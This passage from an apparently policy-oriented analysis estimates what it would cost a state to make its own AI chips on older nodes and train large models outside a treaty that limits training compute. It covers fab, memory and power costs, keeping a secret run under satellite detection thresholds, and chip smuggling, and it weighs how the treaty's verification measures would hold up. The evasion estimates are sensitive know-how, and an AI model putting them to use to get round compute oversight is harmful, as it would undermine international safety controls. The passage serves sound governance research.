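The older node makes the fab cheaper, but it adds much more than that saving to the cost of the data centre. Neither total includes the cost of developing the manufacturing process or of a memory chip factory. Experiments, failed runs and researchers' pay would add to both totals.

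For small runs, the fab accounts for almost all of the cost. A cluster of 2,300 V100-class chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days and would cost $28 million to $45 million, but the fab would cost billions. A state that already had a suitable fab would need to set aside only about 55 wafers for the cluster.

### Compared with what states already spend

Some of these figures cover a year and others a whole programme, so they give only a sense of scale.

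| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pakistan's military, 2024 | about $10 billion |
| Australia's military, 2024 | about $34 billion |
| The Manhattan Project, in today's dollars | over $30 billion |
| Chinese state funds for older-node chips since 2014 | over $40 billion |
| AI chips sold worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 | $60 billion |
| Amazon's capital spending, 2025 | over $100 billion |

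The figure for China comes from FAS's *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips*, and the worldwide sales figure is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips.

Spread over four years, the 10²⁶ FLOP programme would cost $1.2 billion to $4 billion a year. That is 3 to 12 percent of Australia's military budget, comparable to a large weapons programme. It is 12 to 40 percent of Pakistan's, a share a government might accept only if it thought its survival was at stake. A cluster that could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would cost about as much as the Manhattan Project even at 12nm, and more than $100 billion at 28nm.

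### The case that governments would pay

Governments already subsidize chipmaking capacity that companies wouldn't build on their own, even when national survival isn't at stake. I-Connect007 reports that the European Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for the TSMC plant in Dresden, which will mainly make chips for cars. In India, a consortium proposed a 65nm plant for about $3 billion, of which the national government was to pay half and the state government another 20 to 25 percent, according to SemiAnalysis' *India's Semiconductor Scam*.

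China has gone further by accepting high production costs. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that making AI chips by exposing each wafer repeatedly on older machines, as SMIC does, wouldn't make economic sense for most fabs, including TSMC's and Samsung's. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, agrees that the method is slow, expensive and wasteful, but warns that China could still use it to make enough chips to speed up its AI progress.

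A government also doesn't have to earn back what it spends, so Khan and Mann's warning about unaffordable computing applies to it less than to a company.

### What could run out before the money

The opposing argument is that the penalty grows with the size of the training run. A tenfold penalty adds $19 million to the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run and $19 billion to that of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. A state that can easily afford the first may be unable to pay the second, so whether its budget could absorb the penalty depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs.

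Equipment is harder to get than money. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite restrictions, and that weak rules on servicing let Chinese fabs keep restricted machines running. A state cut off by every major supplier would have neither advantage. The Indian project also had an offer from Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, to supply the 65nm process and take half the plant's capacity. An isolated state would have to develop the process itself and pay for all the capacity.

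Memory has the same problem. The 12nm cluster would need about 2.3 million gigabytes of HBM, which would cost only $35 million at the earlier price of $15 per gigabyte. If the three companies that make it refused to sell, the state would have to use slower memory or build another factory.

Spending more would not shorten the wait much either. The Dresden plant is scheduled to take more than three years from the start of construction to its first chips, even with an experienced owner and willing suppliers. A new team would then have to raise its yield. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, five times the rate in the table, a wafer would provide about 8 usable V100-sized dies instead of 42, even after the manufacturer switched off faulty blocks. At that yield, the small fab would take more than two years, instead of six months, to supply the 12nm cluster.

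For a secret project, the extra electricity that older chips use is a bigger problem for avoiding detection than for the budget. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The 12nm cluster would draw 158 megawatts. If the state stayed below 10 megawatts to avoid detection, it could run only about 15,000 of the V100-class chips, and 10²⁶ FLOP would take 4.3 years. Under the same limit, it would take 1.3 years with H100s and 19 years with the 28nm chips.

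A secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP that drew no more than 10 megawatts would take 16 days on 12nm chips and 70 days on 28nm chips.

### Would a freeze stop the gap from widening?

Leading chips keep getting cheaper relative to their performance. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year between 2023 and 2025 (90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, making it about 37 times as cost-effective.

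If a state's own chips never improved, a penalty of 5 today would grow to 17 in three years and 37 in five. That is probably too pessimistic, because much of the improvement comes from design, which the state could copy at 12nm. Epoch AI's measure also uses peak speeds and the price of the chip alone, and the cost of servers and buildings may not fall as quickly.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members would restrict research into better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Epoch AI's data suggest this could work, because performance per dollar improves mainly with new generations of chips. It grew by only 6 percent a year between 2023 and mid-2024, when Nvidia's H100 generation made up most of the spending, then roughly doubled in a year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips. At 6 percent a year, the gap would grow 1.8-fold in a decade, compared with 54-fold at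 49 percent.

But the freeze would have to cover more than AI chips, because phone makers use the same leading nodes. If they kept paying for denser transistors, AI chips could benefit as soon as the treaty lapsed.

A freeze could narrow the gap, because a state outside the treaty could keep improving its designs while members did not. A 12nm chip like the G5 would cut that state's penalty from about 5 to between 1 and 2.5, depending on how well the real chip performed.

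The freeze would also make the penalty matter less. Members couldn't train above a fixed limit, so an outsider would only have to exceed that limit, even if it did so inefficiently.

### What treaty drafters rely on

Scher and colleagues set that limit at 10²⁴ FLOP for new models and 10²³ for further training of existing ones. The first is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. They chose a low number partly because better algorithms would make a model of any given size more capable. With H100s at $2.95 an hour, a run at the 10²⁴ limit costs $2.1 million, so a cost penalty of any plausible size would do little to keep a state from exceeding it.

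They think a state without chips would need a "lengthy and conspicuous" effort to learn to make them, and they designed the treaty to make that effort harder rather than relying on cost. Members would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor. Both the United States and China would have to consent even to sales of AI chipmaking equipment between members, because a fab can supply chips for many years after its owner leaves the agreement. The treaty also provides for sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a dangerous project, neither of which is included in the budget above.

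*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes similar measures: watching for new fabs, restricting equipment and materials, and inspecting existing fabs. It suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down.

Members would need authorisation to sell an outsider equipment for making chips at 28nm or better, but the rule doesn't cover 40nm equipment. Extending the earlier estimate by one more node gives a cost of $20 billion to $27 billion and a power draw of 1.3 gigawatts for a 40nm cluster that could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Few states could afford such a cluster, and it would be impossible to hide. A cluster for 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would cost only $200 million to $270 million and draw 13 megawatts. Node names are also a poor guide to what a machine can do, as SMIC showed by making 7nm chips with older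 scanners. A rule based on each machine's capabilities would be harder to evade.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how far the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model can fall before each safeguard stops working. They think fabs for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret today, and expect this to remain true for some years. As the amount of computing needed falls, a smaller and simpler fab would be enough, and building one in secret would become feasible.

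The cost estimates support only part of that argument. With a lower threshold, a fab has to make fewer wafers, but it still needs at least one of every machine. The fab becomes much simpler only if the state can also move to an older node, which a low threshold makes affordable.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become a problem before hidden fabs do, since a fab is larger and easier to find. Prices also support this expectation. A state willing to spend at least $5 billion on making its own 12nm chips for 10²⁶ FLOP could instead buy the 29,000 smuggled H100s it would need at about $140,000 each, more than five times the normal price, and still break even. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI's data, report that smaller companies and unknown owners outside China hold about 3.4 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the state would need less than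 1 percent of those. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, about 300 H100s would be enough.
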